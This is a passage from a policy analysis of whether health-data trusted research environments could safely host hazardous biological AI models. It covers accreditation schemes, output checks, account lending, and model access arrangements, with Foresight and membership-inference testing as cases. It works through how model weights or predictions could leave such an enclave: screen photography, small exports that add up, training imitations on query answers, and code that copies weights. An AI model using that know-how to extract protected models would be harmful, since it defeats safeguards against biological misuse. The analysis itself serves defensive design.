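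Under the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Processor Accreditation Guidance* (2024), an organisation that wants to become a processor must submit evidence that its security, controls and processes are satisfactory. The Authority assesses the controls, but a separate Research Accreditation Panel with an independent chair decides on accreditation. Few organisations have passed for every kind of work. The UK Data Service (2025) wrote that its own accreditation allowed work "very few organisations are accredited to do".

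Researchers have to complete Safe Researcher Training and get approval for each project. Their accreditation lasts five years. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disclose personal information from these records without authority. By contrast, in the 2026 case UK Biobank could only ban the hospitals and enforce its contract with them.

The scheme doesn't cover most of the data in this field. As passed, the Act's research powers excluded bodies that only provide health services or adult social care, and UK Biobank is a charity rather than a public authority.

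### NHS rules and the SATRE specification

The health department's 2022 guidelines made secure data environments the default way for researchers to use NHS data, and organised their requirements under the Five Safes. Organisations that handle NHS patient data must also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, a yearly self-assessment that auditors check at larger bodies. NHS England separately accredits individual environments, and UK Biobank's is not yet accredited.

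SATRE (the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments) is a specification written by TRE operators, researchers and members of the public, and first released in 2023. It lists the features a good TRE should have and separates mandatory ones from optional ones. Operators score themselves against it, which helps a new host find gaps, but a high score reflects only the operator's opinion of its own platform.

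Many hosts also hold a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

| Scheme | What the check covers | Who checks | When | If the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Act: environment | Security, controls and processes | Statistics Authority assesses, panel decides | On application and at renewal | It cannot process data under the Act |
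| Digital Economy Act: researcher | Training and experience | Authority, overseen by the panel | Every five years | She cannot use the data |
| Digital Economy Act: project | Public benefit and ethics | Authority, overseen by the panel | Each project | The project cannot start |
| NHS toolkit | Data security across the organisation | The organisation, plus auditors at larger bodies | Yearly | NHS bodies may withhold data |
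| SATRE | Governance, computing, data management and support | The operator | Whenever it likes | Nothing |
| ISO 27001 | How the organisation manages security risks | A certification company | Every three years, with yearly visits | It loses the certificate |

### The 2026 guidance on human genomic data

When ministers published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* in July 2026, they acknowledged that the UK government had not previously made clear how it expected organisations holding human genomic data to share it. The guidance covers four bodies that receive government funding: Genomics England, UK Biobank, Our Future Health (which is recruiting up to five million adults) and the NIHR BioResource, a panel of volunteers for health studies. According to the ministers' summary in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), its three parts deal with the Five Safes, users outside the UK, and protective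 security.

The first part recommends that holders:

- provide genomic data only through secure data environments with an "appropriately robust" airlock for data and tools, in both directions;
- assess each user and the organisation sponsoring the project before granting access;
- normally refuse users or sponsors with a history of data breaches or misuse;
- approve only projects meant to benefit human health or the wider public.

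The rule on past breaches could exclude many people if holders apply it literally. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one researcher had been careless with data. Other researchers accidentally published participants' records on GitHub. If every such accident counts, many large universities have a history of breaches. The word "normally" in the rule leaves the four holders room to distinguish a careless upload from a sale, but they may draw that line differently.

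The guidance treats access by applicants from abroad as an international transfer of data, even if the files never leave a British server. The data holder can approve a researcher in Paris without further steps on this point, because UK regulations recognise France's data protection as adequate, meaning "not materially lower" than the UK's. Before a researcher in Shanghai logs in, the holder must complete a transfer risk assessment. Genomic data will probably fall into the "high harm risk" category. If the assessment suggests that China's protections fall short, the holder must add safeguards.

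This test depends on where the user is, so the Shanghai researcher would apparently not need an assessment while visiting Manchester. Ministers mentioned "biological security risks" as a reason for the guidance, but the test measures how well a country protects personal data, and a country with excellent privacy law could still run a weapons programme.

The third part sets expectations for physical security and for managing insider risk (the danger from people who already have legitimate access), both of which an enclave would need.

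The guidance makes recommendations and creates no new offence or licence, but holders cannot necessarily ignore it. UK Biobank had to get official approval before reopening its platform, and as a charity that depends on public money and NHS data, it has little choice about meeting the conditions. A private company with its own collection of genomes does not depend on either, and the guidance does not cover it. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) adds that existing research rules still apply, including each study sponsor's duty to oversee how researchers use the data.

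### What UK Biobank's certificate covered

For years, UK Biobank described its controls in terms of the Five Safes without the independent assessment that medConfidential wanted, although outsiders had examined parts of the organisation.

UK Biobank has held a certificate for its information security management since October 2012, and the current one runs to May 2028. BSI's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) applies to the management system and "not to the products or services" of the organisation. An auditor checks that the organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls and keeps reviewing them, but the organisation decides how much risk to accept. UK Biobank could therefore hold a valid certificate while researchers exported files that nobody inspected.

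NHS England, which supplies health records to UK Biobank, also audited it remotely in 2025. Such audits check whether a recipient is keeping to its data-sharing agreement. NHS England had more effect by withholding GP records until the platform had an output check.

*How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, from HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, calls for independent oversight and accreditation. In June 2026, UK Biobank's own committee recommended that the platform meet the government's requirements for secure data environments, which had not yet been published. UK Biobank expects NHS England to assess the platform by the end of 2027 but also expects to replace it in 2028, so the accreditation may have to be repeated within a year or so.

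The data protection regulator may still give some weight to how an organisation describes itself. Its draft guidance of August 2026 names the Five Safes as a framework that may help an organisation show it has suitable safeguards, according to Mondaq's *ICO Consults On Draft Guidance On Anonymisation And Pseudonymisation For Research* (2026). But under the draft, putting records in a TRE does not make them anonymous, and the host still has to assess whether somebody could identify the people in them.

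### European and American requirements

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require secure environments across the EU. Researchers with a permit will analyse health data in a "secure processing environment", which must restrict access to named people, log what they do and undergo regular audits. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, and those on human genomic data from 2031. In September 2026, the European Commission consulted on a regulation for HealthData@EU, the infrastructure that will connect national systems. It planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year and apply it from 26 March 2029, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

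Unusually, the regulation's list of health data includes data on pathogens that affect people. It bans using the data to develop harmful products, including weapons. But its export rule only stops users from downloading personal data, and a virus's genome is not personal data. An environment could therefore comply fully and still release the kind of file that Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep inside.

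In the US, the NIH sets security rules for the repositories that hold controlled-access genomic data and the researchers who download it. Repositories have to meet a "moderate" federal security baseline, according to *Updated NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, a blog post by DNAnexus, which sells compliant platforms. Since January 2025, researchers who keep the data on their own institution's computers have had to attest that those systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information.

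Attestations are also self-reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends that the NIH "proactively and comprehensively monitor" whether researchers comply. GAO also calls for the NIH to track how much researchers use genetic services from companies with ties to countries of concern.

US federal standards use "moderate" for systems where a breach would have a serious adverse effect and "high" where the effect would be severe or catastrophic. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would belong at "high", the level that the US health department's security office wanted for All of Us. An enclave that copied the NIH's baseline for genomic repositories would therefore start at too low a level.

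### Whether one approval counts elsewhere

Researchers who use several platforms would save time if each accepted the others' vetting. The accreditation scheme under the Digital Economy Act comes closest to this. In 2020 the ONS opened a single online service where researchers can gain accreditation and apply for data held by the ONS or other accredited processors, according to ADR UK's *ONS launches new Research Accreditation Service* (2020). The scheme is spreading. Research Data Scotland began to align with the Act on 30 October 2025, according to its *About the Digital Economy Act*.

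Accredited researchers don't have to prove their training again for each new project, but they must still justify the project itself. ADR UK's *Accredited researcher with an approved project* (2024) defines the status as requiring both accreditation and project approval. Nobody appears to have measured how much time the shared service saves.

The health platforms have not gone as far towards common accreditation. UK Biobank, Genomics England and All of Us each run their own registration, require their own training and sign their own agreements with institutions. A scientist who wants to use all three must meet each platform's requirements, and her university may have signed with only two. The All of Us data passport removes repeated vetting only within All of Us. The July 2026 guidance gives four British data holders similar criteria, which could make it easier for them to trust each other's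 decisions, but ministers did not announce any mutual recognition.

Biological AI enclaves could share vetting more easily than health data environments can, because so few exist that they could agree on common terms from the start. But a front institution that deceived one host would then gain entry to all of them. Hosts would be safer sharing only the slow, factual checks, such as proof of identity, employment and training, and each judging the intended use itself. Existing accreditation would save little of that work. Safe Researcher Training teaches people to protect the subjects of statistics, and passing it is no evidence that someone can recognise a dangerous sequence or be trusted with one.

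### What an enclave could adopt

An enclave could adopt many of these practices unchanged. An ISO 27001 management system works the same way whether the server holds diagnoses or model weights. So do outside audits, staff training, checks on insiders and the separation of assessors from the panel that decides. UK Biobank's new 24-hour limit for reporting serious incidents to its board would also suit an enclave, but the enclave would need a government contact to alert too, because a stolen model is an immediate danger to the public.

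None of the schemes above tests whether a host could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. Their auditors mostly check for good practice against criminals, careless users and dishonest employees. A state can bribe or coerce staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. A 2023 draft report by NIST, the US standards agency, found a lack of specific security guidance and gaps in policy on national security threats even for human genomes, where the field has had longer to prepare.

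None of these schemes tests judgement about biological hazard either. Under the British criteria, projects are judged on whether they would benefit the public. A study of how a flu virus might escape current vaccines plainly could, but it could also produce a list of mutations that help the virus escape them. Assessors would need an agreed scale of hazard to decide whether a host had handled such a project properly, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field does not have one yet.

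An accrediting body could begin with two practical tests. In the first, it would hire specialists to spend several months trying to steal a harmless dummy model, with help from an employee who is in on the exercise. In the second, it would slip known sequences of concern into ordinary export requests and count how many the host's reviewers catch. UK Biobank's platform would have failed a much simpler version of the second test, in which the request contained an ordinary table of participants' records.

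## Why checks built for privacy do not detect biological hazards

An output check that caught tables of participants' records would probably have stopped the exports behind the UK Biobank listings. It would do little to stop a result that carries a capability hazard, the risk that an output, dataset or model makes its holder more able to cause biological harm. The checker would be looking for data about individual people, and a result can carry this hazard whoever the data came from.

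The argument that privacy checks miss this hazard has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Disclosure control exists to stop a released result from revealing a fact about an identifiable person.
2. Combining more people into each figure usually lowers that risk, so a host can write its rules as numbers, such as a minimum count of 10.
3. A capability hazard depends on what somebody could do with the result.
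4. Summarising the data can raise that risk, because a good summary picks out the part worth knowing, and specialists have not agreed on a number that marks the limit.
5. Therefore a result can satisfy every privacy rule and still be hazardous.

Privacy rules are numerical enough for software to do some of the checking, as the title of *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) suggests. Many specialists treat the numbers as rules of thumb and rely on judgement, but they are judging the statistics rather than the subject matter. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) describes the idea of "safe statistics", in which specialists examine a statistic's mathematical characteristics to decide whether it carries any meaningful risk of disclosure. A checker who has learned to assess a survival curve can therefore assess one about asthma or unemployment,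 and can get through many results quickly. Assessing a capability hazard, however, depends almost entirely on the subject.

The fourth premise is that summarising data can raise the risk. Someone with unlimited skill and time could calculate any summary from the data, so for them the data is at least as dangerous as the summary. But real people have limited skill and time, and a summary can give them the results of work they might not have been able to do. Not every summary does this. The average score of several thousand proteins, for example, does not show which protein to make. A checker therefore cannot assume that a summary is either safer or more dangerous than the data.

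### A hay fever table and a laundry enzyme

Suppose a table of hay fever patients in one town shows that three are over 90. The table would fail the privacy checks at Genomics England, OpenSAFELY and All of Us, because each sets its minimum count above three. They are right to block it, since a neighbour might recognise one of the three. But the count would not help anyone carry out a biological attack, whether it was three or 30.

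Suppose a detergent company wants a grease-removing enzyme to work in cold water. The enzyme is a chain of 300 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A chemist could replace any one of them with any of 19 others, which gives 5,700 versions with a single change. The company measures them all and keeps the results in a TRE, where a researcher analyses them and asks to export the best four.

| Rank | Change to the enzyme | Cleaning power in cold water (original = 1) |
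|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 87, first substitute | 3.4 |
| 2 | Position 87, second substitute | 2.9 |
| 3 | Position 212 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Position 40 | 1.2 |

The list contains no personal data, so it passes every privacy check. It would also pass if the protein came from a dangerous virus and the last column measured something harmful, because the layout and numbers could be identical. According to *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), TRE guidelines on outputs typically concern tables, graphs and aggregated results that a checker can read and assess by eye. A checker can read this list, but cannot tell from it what the protein does in a living cell.

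The usual ways of making a table safer do not help much either.

| Privacy technique | Effect on the enzyme list |
|---|---|
| Minimum count | None, because no row counts people |
| Removing identifiers | None, because there are no people to identify |
| Rounding to whole numbers | The scores become 3, 3, 2 and 1, and position 87 still comes first |
| Merging categories | "Positions 81 to 90" still cuts the search from 5,700 versions to 190 |

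A rival laboratory that can test 100 versions a week would need 57 weeks to try all 5,700. If it knows that position 87 matters, it can try the 19 versions at that position in the first week. The host could merge the positions into much broader groups, but that would make the list useless to the honest chemist too.

Privacy techniques work well in health research but poorly for biological hazards, mainly because health researchers usually don't need the details these techniques hide. An epidemiologist studying antidepressants wants to know how many people take them and at what ages, not who they are, so the host can hide identities and still show her the pattern. A chemist wants to know which change to a molecule works, and anyone misusing a similar result about a virus would want exactly the same information. The closest equivalent in health research is the study of rare diseases, where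 the finding may be about a single patient.

Genomics England's rule on genetic variants allows lists of fewer than 300 significant ones but not bulk lists. This makes sense for human genomes, because a bulk list could help someone identify a participant. A similar rule for the enzyme would have the wrong effect, because it would allow a list of the 299 best versions and block the thousands that don't clean anything.

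Limits on file size have a similar weakness. Suppose the company's instruments also produced a gigabyte of raw scores. OpenSAFELY's 16-megabyte limit would block that file, and a download of that size might set off an alarm at All of Us. But the researcher could write a 47-byte sentence instead: "Changes at position 87 work best in cold water." A competitor with a small laboratory would probably prefer that sentence to the raw file. The researcher could also memorise the sentence and leave without submitting anything to the airlock.

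The size limit does protect the dataset of raw scores, which someone would need to train an AI model on the enzyme, but it does not protect the finding.

### Comparing the two risks

| | Privacy risk | Capability hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Who could suffer harm | People in the data, and sometimes their relatives | Anyone, including people with no connection to the data |
| Whether the host can bound the harm in advance | Largely, because it knows whose records it holds | Not if the result concerns something that spreads |
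| What the checker must know | Statistics, earlier releases, and what outsiders may know about participants | The biology, what others have already published, and what a user would still need |
| Whether checking exposes the checker to the hazard | Slightly, since she may learn a fact about a stranger | Yes, since she learns whatever makes the result dangerous |
| Whether consent helps | Yes, if a participant accepts the risk | No |
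| Whether removing identifiers helps | Usually | No |

A breach of UK Biobank's records would be serious and could affect half a million volunteers, but they are a known group that UK Biobank can contact. Some biological harms are also limited. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that toxins and pathogens that don't spread between people can injure large groups but are self-limited. They want developers to test models first for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, where the harm has no such limit.

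The most practical difference is what a checker needs to know. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* sets out questions that people still debate when deciding whether to restrict a result, including what damage the information could do in the wrong hands, what criteria should apply before restricting it, and how widely to share it. The answers also depend on the state of the field. Pannu and colleagues stress that a model matters for security to the extent that it adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. A checker would similarly have to compare a finding with the published literature, and the answer could change from month to month.

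OpenSAFELY can use a course and an assessment to train a researcher to check outputs. Training one person to answer the questions above would be much harder, and software cannot yet replace that person. Feldman and colleagues write that comparing a new sequence with known pathogens misses novel designs "by construction", because the method looks for resemblance. They add that nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether it will cause disease. A specialist who examines a list carefully might therefore still not know whether it is dangerous without laboratory work, which might itself be too dangerous to do.

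Checkers can also spread hazardous information when they explain a rejection. When Genomics England's airlock team rejects a file, it explains why and suggests changes, which is good practice when the problem is a small count. But explaining just as fully why a biological result is dangerous could alert a researcher to a danger she had not noticed.

### Protecting a dataset

Supporters of the health research model can fairly reply that much of what a biological AI enclave would protect consists of records, and health platforms have methods for stopping records from leaving. A restricted pathogen dataset might have one row for each variant of a virus, with its sequence and a measurement of what it does. The host knows exactly which rows it holds, so software can compare an export with them. A person can also recognise a table with one row per variant. Neither check requires judging the biology.

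This protection achieves much of what Bloomfield and colleagues want from the Biosecurity Data Levels. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post such data online where "no one can track who downloads it". An enclave that releases findings but keeps every record inside would meet that aim. In the enzyme example, a rival who obtains the four best versions can make a better detergent, but cannot train a model on the 5,700 measurements without having seen them.

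Keeping the records inside the research environment would protect much less if developers could build an equally capable model from public sequences, which Bloomfield and colleagues accept is possible. The reply also does not refute the finding.

Several other controls transfer for the same reason, which is that they work whatever the file is about:

- **Closed exits by default.** Nothing leaves until somebody approves it, which was not the case on UK Biobank's platform before the closure.
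- **Logs.** A record of who opened which data and exported which files helps an investigator in either field, although it cannot bring a dangerous result back.
- **Two-person review.** OpenSAFELY has two checkers review each file independently, which makes a careless approval less likely. Two statisticians would both pass the enzyme list, however, so at least one reviewer would have to know the biology.
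- **Attention to small releases that add up.** Privacy checkers already look for these to guard against differencing.

Small releases of pathogen data would usually add up in a simpler way. If the enzyme researcher exported 20 scores at a time, none of her files would look like the company's dataset, but after 285 exports she would have all of it. The host can count the records that have already left, so it could limit how many are exported from a dataset. A limit would not help with findings, since the first 20 scores might include the only ones that matter.

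To control volume, Bloomfield and colleagues propose limiting how much data a user can obtain in a given period and using software to look for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in downloads. The software does not need to read the files' contents, which protects researchers' privacy but means it cannot recognise a dangerous sentence. To avoid false alarms, it also needs a good record of normal behaviour, which a new enclave would not have.

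Feldman and colleagues propose adding up a wider range of warning signs on each account. If the total passed a numerical threshold, a person would review the account before anyone suspended it. The total measures how suspicious an account looks, which is easier to define than how dangerous a finding is.

The "safe data" principle only partly applies to biological hazards. Removing names is pointless when the records describe viruses, but giving each project only the data it needs works in both fields. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to store numerical summaries of sequences, such as counts of short stretches of genetic code. This is partly similar to replacing dates of birth with age bands, because the user never gets the full sequence. However, a summary is useful to an honest researcher only if it preserves some of the biology, and a harmful model could learn from that too.

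### Reviewing a finding before it leaves

For "safe outputs", Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that an enclave could release only aggregate measures, statistics, or written summaries of dangerous procedures that a reviewer has judged "non-actionable". The enclave could also require researchers to state any biosecurity concerns they had identified and where their data came from.

The preference for aggregates comes from privacy protection, where it makes sense. In the enzyme study, however, the position with the highest average score is an aggregate, and it is also the most useful fact in the dataset. Requiring summaries to be non-actionable addresses the hazard much more directly, because it concerns what a reader could do with them. But Bloomfield and colleagues do not explain how a reviewer would decide whether a summary is actionable. They rely more on classifying data before anyone collects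 them, which at least happens before there is a finding to contain.

US policy on risky biology also places most of the review before the work starts. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the previous rules on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could have severe consequences for society and could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment. The consequences for society can include an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information.

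A scientist applying for federal money must state in writing whether the proposed work meets the definition. If it might, a committee at her institution, with at least five members who understand the science, helps her assess the risks and benefits. A new national body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. Its members are to include experts in molecular biology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The institution must also protect any sensitive information its committee sees, for instance with non-disclosure agreements, though reviewers who sign them will still know what they have read.

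The rules on publication are much looser. A project's plan for reducing risk can include telling a journal's publisher about the work before submitting the paper. If a journal wants authors to identify such research in their cover letters, the authors must describe the precautions they took and the status of the committee's review. Journals "should consider" setting up their own procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than ordinary peer review. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish.

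That leaves much of the decision to publishers. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, requires the benefits of publishing potentially harmful information to outweigh the risks. Springer may consult experts or send a manuscript to reviewers specifically to assess how someone could misuse it. It declines papers whose risks outweigh their benefits, and may retract or remove published ones. By then readers may have copies, and an author may have posted the manuscript online before any journal saw it. An airlock has an advantage over a journal here because the host can review a result before anyone outside has it.

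The numbers in the US policy concern procedure. Scientists have 24 hours to report work that may have become dangerous, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not covered. The test for the hazard itself is whether scientists with relevant expertise would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, written for clients of the law firm Butler Snow, says that deciding whether research is banned or needs review will often require scientific judgement. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance.

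Some specialists want to leave less room for judgement. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research that both experts and AI systems could apply. Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules to specify which virus families, data types and quantities they cover. Yet Pannu and colleagues, who include Bloomfield, warn against relying on lists of pathogens when testing AI models. Lists are easy to follow, but they cannot anticipate new techniques and may create false confidence, so the paper recommends testing what a model can do.

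These positions are compatible if hosts use the list for datasets and experts judge abilities and findings. A host can check whether a dataset concerns a listed virus family and contains more than a set number of measurements, but it cannot look up what a new result would let somebody do. RAND's criteria might make experts' decisions more consistent, but the experts would still have to predict the outcome of an experiment.

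The US policy also covers little of the work that an enclave's users would do. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that meets its definitions. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. In *Nature*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research (work that could serve both good and harmful ends) reflect emerging risks from AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Until policies cover computational results, an enclave's host will often have to decide for itself whether a ranked list or a written conclusion may leave the enclave.

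## Vetted people and closed settings when the asset is a model

Checks on people and workspaces look easier to transfer to models than output checks, because they don't require anyone to judge a result. An identity check or a server with no internet connection works the same way for a virus model as for hospital records. But a health platform vets people mainly to find out whether they will follow its rules. The host of a hazardous model also has to worry about someone who follows every rule and then uses the model's answers to cause harm.

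### What vetting can establish

| Check | What it tells a health platform | What it leaves open for a hazardous model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whom to hold responsible | Whether she intends harm |
| Employer | Which institution will enforce the contract | Whether the institution is a front, or knows what she plans |
| Training | That she knows the rules on confidentiality | Whether she would recognise a dangerous result |
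| Country or sanctions list | Whether a government has already excluded her or her institution | The intentions of everyone else |

Health platforms mostly use the last check to exclude countries, as Genomics England and All of Us do. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts search several US government lists for the applicant and her institution. The lists cover people under sanctions, foreign terrorist organisations, and foreign companies and institutions subject to export restrictions. Hosts would also refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. The lists are easy to search and leave little room for favouritism, but an attacker with a clean record would pass.

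Feldman and colleagues also propose that hosts assess the institution. A biosafety committee, federal funding that comes with oversight, and a record of compliance would all count in its favour, and hosts would require more of these for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. If no institution will sponsor an independent researcher, Feldman and colleagues treat the refusal as a sign of risk, but it is a weak sign because the researcher may not know anyone at a trusted institution.

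None of this measures intent, and a test that tried to would mostly flag honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a host has 2,000 applicants, one of whom is malicious, and an interview that flags 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 100 honest scientists and probably the attacker, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be dangerous. The host could use such an interview to decide whom to look at more closely, but not whom to refuse.

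A health platform wants competent users because most known breaches by academics are mistakes. The host of a hazardous model wants them too, since a careless user could publish something dangerous without noticing. But a skilled virologist could also do more damage than a novice if she wanted to, so her intentions matter more, and the host can't judge them from her skill.

The host can more easily check whether a request fits the applicant's known work. This check would expose a crude cover story, but not a real vaccine researcher with a second purpose.

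### Lent accounts

Vetting covers only the account holder. In two of the three UK Biobank cases, someone UK Biobank had never vetted used a colleague's account. Most login controls are better at preventing account theft than at preventing an owner from sharing the account.

| Measure | Against someone who stole a password | Against an owner who lends the account |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor code | Usually works | Fails, because the owner can pass on the code |
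| Time limit on idle sessions | Helps a little | Fails |
| Hardware key | Usually works | Makes remote lending harder, but the owner can hand over the key |
| Face check at login | Usually works | Fails if the owner logs in and walks away |
| Repeated face checks during a session | Usually works | Works unless the owner stays at the screen |
| Yearly confirmation by the institution | Fails | Works only if somebody notices and reports it |

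Even repeated face checks do not stop an approved researcher from typing in questions for the person beside her. A supervised room would prevent this, but it would exclude people who live far away. A host can also remove an innocent reason for lending accounts by issuing new ones quickly. If a temporary employee can get her own account in two days, her colleagues have less need to share theirs.

After the listings, UK Biobank's oversight committee asked for a review of which access controls depend on what the software can do and which depend on reporting, policy or legal compliance. A new host could usefully draw up the same kind of list before it opens, with a rule against sharing accounts under policy and the yearly confirmation under reporting.

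### Three ways to offer a model

How the host offers the model determines what a borrower or a dishonest user can take. The host can put the weights in the researcher's workspace, answer her queries from a server she cannot log in to, or run her code on a model she never sees.

| | Weights in the workspace | Queries only | Submitted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sees | The whole model | The answer to each query | Approved results from her program |
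| Research it suits | Retraining, and studying how the model works internally | Ranking candidate designs, and comparing predictions with experiments | Measuring accuracy on large test sets, and measuring the effect of retraining |
| Research it hinders | Very little | Retraining and internal study | Trial and error, and work that needs individual designs |
| How a copy could leave | In an exported file | Through an imitation trained on many answers | In the program's output |

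Researchers have the most freedom when the weights are in their workspace, but this also leaves the host with the most to protect. Photographing the screen is less of a threat here than on health platforms. A user can photograph a table of patients, but copying a model with 40 billion weights from a screen that shows 2,000 at a time would take 20 million photographs. Limits on export volume also help. If a host let each user export 100 megabytes a day, a user would need 800 days to remove an 80-gigabyte model.

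Neither obstacle reliably protects every model. A model with 10 million weights would fit in 5,000 photographs. If the hazardous model is a retrained version of an open one, a thief needs only the changes, which may fit in a far smaller file. An administrator with access to the storage could bypass the airlock.

If users can only send queries, the weights stay on a server they cannot enter, and the host can log every query. But users can still keep the answers or train an imitation of the model on them. Suppose a model scores changes to the laundry enzyme, which has 5,700 versions with a single change. A user sending 100 queries a day would have all those scores in 57 days and would no longer need the model for them. Scoring the roughly 16.2 million versions with two changes would take more than 440 years at the same rate. A daily limit therefore protects the model's full range of predictions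 much better than it protects a narrow set of answers.

Hiding the weights also does little to prevent misuse of a borrowed account. Someone using a borrowed OpenSAFELY account would normally see only summaries, but a model's answers to queries may themselves be sensitive.

The third arrangement adapts OpenSAFELY's design, in which researchers send code to data they cannot see. A researcher would write her program using a harmless stand-in model that accepts the same inputs, and the host would run the program on the real model. Someone studying whether the model can predict immune escape might need only one accuracy figure, which reveals little about any particular virus. The host could also let her program retrain the model, then give her the new accuracy but not the retrained weights.

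This would not suit a vaccine designer who needs a particular sequence, because she cannot make an average of thousands of designs in the laboratory. The host would also have to inspect both the program and its output. A program that can read the weights can copy them into a file, so reviewers would have to understand the code, and the host would need strict limits on the type and size of results in case reviewers missed something. As on OpenSAFELY, a program that works on the stand-in may fail on the real model, and the researcher could not look inside the model to find out why.

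A host can give different researchers different kinds of access. Those who rank designs could get limited queries, and those who evaluate or retrain the model could submit code. Only the few projects that study the model's internal workings would see weights, preferably those of a smaller or less dangerous version.

### Foresight, a model that stayed inside

Foresight, a model trained on English health records, is the nearest real test of keeping weights in a closed setting. It treats a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, and learns to predict the next one. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the work, says the team had tried an earlier version in two NHS trusts. Researchers at University College London and King's College London then trained a national version inside NHS England's secure data environment.

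According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, Foresight's training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, a data software company, supplied the computing. NHS England says neither company could see the data, the model or its outputs, and that the trained model always stays in the environment. This is some evidence that health platforms can support large-scale AI training, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubted, although Foresight needed outside suppliers and special equipment.

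The project was paused within weeks of its public launch in May 2025. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as RCGP (2025) confirmed on 4 June. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer conducted a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

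The GPs objected to Foresight's purpose, which belongs under "safe projects", and nobody had reported a leak. David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse it was unclear whether the project had followed the correct processes. NHS England presented Foresight as work on health after the pandemic, while critics saw it as a general model built on data that GPs had shared for one emergency.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from an opponent, medConfidential, whose *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes a preprint that the researchers released in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had run initial tests of its predictions. They had not asked to export any results. medConfidential says the team later applied to move its work to a smaller research environment, which it identifies as the Welsh one.

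The ICO's conclusions are harder to establish. medConfidential says the regulator accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, controlled the data, which removed the basis for the complaint. It also says in the same article that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, records only that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

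NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as paused, and medConfidential wrote after the preprint appeared that it was still paused. Neither mentions a decision to release the weights, delete them or let others use them, so the published position is still the original one, that the trained model remains inside the research environment.

The closed setting did give NHS England the power to stop the project. Had the researchers taken copies to their universities, a pause would have depended on each of them complying. But NHS England paused the project after the model had been trained. Closing access to patients' records does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so before the first training run, a host needs to settle who will control the weights and what will happen to them if approval ends. According to medConfidential, NHS England's data advisory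 group advised that other projects using the COVID-19 data should be open in each application about any plan to create models.

### Testing whether a model reveals its training records

If NHS England considered releasing Foresight, it would need to know whether the model had memorised patient data. Two British research projects worked on this problem. In 2022, GRAIMATTER produced recommendations for TREs that want to release trained models. In 2023, SACRO produced software to help output checkers, including tools that simulate attacks on a model.

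One such attack is called membership inference. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict complications of diabetes. A tester takes 500 patients whose records were in the training data and 500 whose records were not, and uses the model's answers to guess which are which. Random guessing would get about 500 right. If the attack gets 900 right, the model's answers reveal whose records were in the training data, perhaps because its predictions are more confident for those patients. If it gets 510 right, this attack has found almost nothing. Other attacks try to recover a missing detail, such as a diagnosis, about a person whose other details the attacker knows. A few types of model store some of the training records in the saved file, so the tester does not need an attack to find them.

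In October 2026 the ICO raised similar concerns about large AI models. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, a law firm's summary, says a model may fall under data protection law if personal data embedded in it could let someone single out a person, link records about them or extract the data. The ICO wants developers to assess this case by case, considering the model's technical features and safeguards.

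A biological model trained only on viruses contains no personal data, so it would pass all of these tests whatever its capabilities. Someone could adapt the attack to test whether a model had memorised particular virus measurements, but a good result would not show that the model was safe.

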